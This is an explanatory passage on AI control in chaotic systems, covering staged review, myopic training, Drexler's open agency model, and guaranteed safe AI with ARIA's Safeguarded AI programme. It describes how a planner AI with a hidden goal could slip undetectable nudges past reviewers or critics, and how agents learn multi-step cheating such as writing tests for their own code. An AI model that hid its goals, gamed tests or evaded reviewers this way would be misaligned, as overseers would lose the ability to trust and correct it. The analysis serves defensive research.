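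A reviewer can approve a plan one part at a time, looking at the results of each part before deciding on the next. The new measurements matter a great deal in a chaotic system. For example, a reviewer with data accurate to 0.0001 cannot detect in advance the nudge that puts the doubling map at 0.5 instead of 0.8 at step 20. If the reviewer measures again at step 10, the forecast for step 20 is accurate to about 0.1, which is enough to show that the state is heading for somewhere near 0.5. A change of only 0.0003 at that point would send it back towards 0.8. The new measurement helps only if the reviewer knows that 0.5 is a bad outcome and can act on the system.

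Stages can also help the planner. If the planner can measure again and propose a new nudge at step 10, it can hit the window at step 20 with data accurate to 5 parts in a million. A single nudge at the start requires data a thousand times more precise. The later nudge may also have to be a thousand times larger, up to about 0.001, and the reviewer has another chance to question it. The reviewer can remove most of the planner's advantage by giving it only the results the next stage needs.

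Each stage should be shorter than the reviewer's predictability horizon, or the reviewer will be approving effects that nobody on the reviewer's side can forecast. Reviews also take time, and some actions can't stop halfway. For example, a surgeon can't wait a day for approval between two steps of an operation.

Training can support staged review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes short-sighted training, in which an AI system learns only from results within a limited period, so training doesn't reward it for preparing a trick that would succeed later. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this with a reviewer's approval of each step. The combination prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps, including in a programming task where the agent writes the tests for its own later code. But the training removes only the incentive from later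 results, so if an agent has a hidden goal from another source, the reviewer still has to judge each stage.

### Separating the planner from its critics

Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, proposed organising AI systems so that such checks become routine. In his open agency model, several systems propose plans, independent critics help people choose one, and other systems carry it out in small steps, each with its own budget and deadline. Monitoring then guides changes to the plan. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that plans and acts for its own goals, and whose plans people may be unable to read.

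The critics could run the disturbance test and the sensitivity analysis, and several proposers would give the reviewer alternatives to choose from at random. Drexler also suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. This rule would put pressure on plans that rely on fine-tuned nudges, which are hard to explain without revealing their purpose. Budgets matter less, since changing a plan's starting time uses no extra resources.

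Drexler stresses that the model separates roles, not abilities, so very capable systems could fill any of them. If copies of one system both propose and criticise plans, they may share the same blind spots or the same hidden goal. A proposer that understands the world much better than its critics could also include a nudge they fail to notice, so the critics would need access to its model and data as well as its plan. Drexler accepts that this process is slower than letting one system act by itself, so it suits building a factory better than driving a car.

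### Guaranteeing safety with a world model

A more ambitious proposal would have the critics in an open agency produce mathematical guarantees instead of opinions. The engineer David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, sketched one version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops it further and describes three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the chance that it does not.

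The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible effects. A model can fail to do this for small nudges. Suppose it gives the starting value of the doubling map to within 0.0001 and treats all values in that range as equally likely. It predicts a 1 per cent chance of reaching the window at step 20, with or without the planner's nudge. If the planner knows the starting value well enough to aim, the real chance with the nudge is 100 per cent, and the guarantee is false.

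Dalrymple and colleagues allow a model to list everything that might be the case instead of assigning a probability to every possibility. The verifier must then check the worst case. For the doubling map, the worst case is that the planner knows the starting value exactly, so the verifier can no longer rule out that the nudge leads to the window. The guarantee is correct but useless, because the verifier would reject nearly any plan that touches the system. The verifier can prove a more useful limit if the planner's choices are restricted. If the planner has only four approved options and each has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the window, the verifier can prove, without knowing anything about the planner's data, that the chance of reaching it is at most 4 per cent.

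Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that chaos makes accurate world models impossible. The first is that a safety guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If the model fails with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is 98 per cent after 20 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. The second is that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But a feedback plan can be reliable without an accurate long-range forecast, and the AI's model may be better than its reviewers'. The third is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

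Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any guarantees from formal verification would cover only rough approximations of the real world over short periods. He points out that engineers verified the software of NASA's Perseverance lander, but this didn't prove that it would land safely on Mars. He also expects that the necessary data about starting conditions won't be available. For example, researchers at Google recently mapped about one millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal, since some of its goals are much narrower, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

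*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, it may be enough to prove that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which doesn't require a precise starting state. The post also accepts guarantees that cover short periods. If a backup controller is ready to take over, the verifier only has to show that, for the next two steps, the system will stay in a condition from which the backup could rescue it. Monitoring would switch to the backup if the real system departed from the model. This works well in the doubling map, where an uncertainty of 0.0001 grows to only 0.0004 in two steps, so the verifier can still make a definite prediction.

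Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who discussed the proposal in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that it only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches the world. In a reply to the later post, he supported monitoring but said it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That goes too far if the guarantee depends on a model, because monitoring checks whether the model still holds. His doubt that anyone can produce useful overestimates for complicated systems is harder to answer. Another commenter asked what a correct overestimate of human psychology would look like, and nobody has shown one.

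The largest attempt to develop the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally planned to show that AI could control important systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such checks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than he expected, so the programme no longer needed to train its own specialised systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 version of the programme's plan moves £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs, and says that timely international agreement on the checks has become less likely.

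The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading example was a firewall with a proof that it works correctly. Power grids and other physical systems remain among its aims. Software is a much easier case than weather or people, because its rules are exact and a verifier can read its starting state without error.
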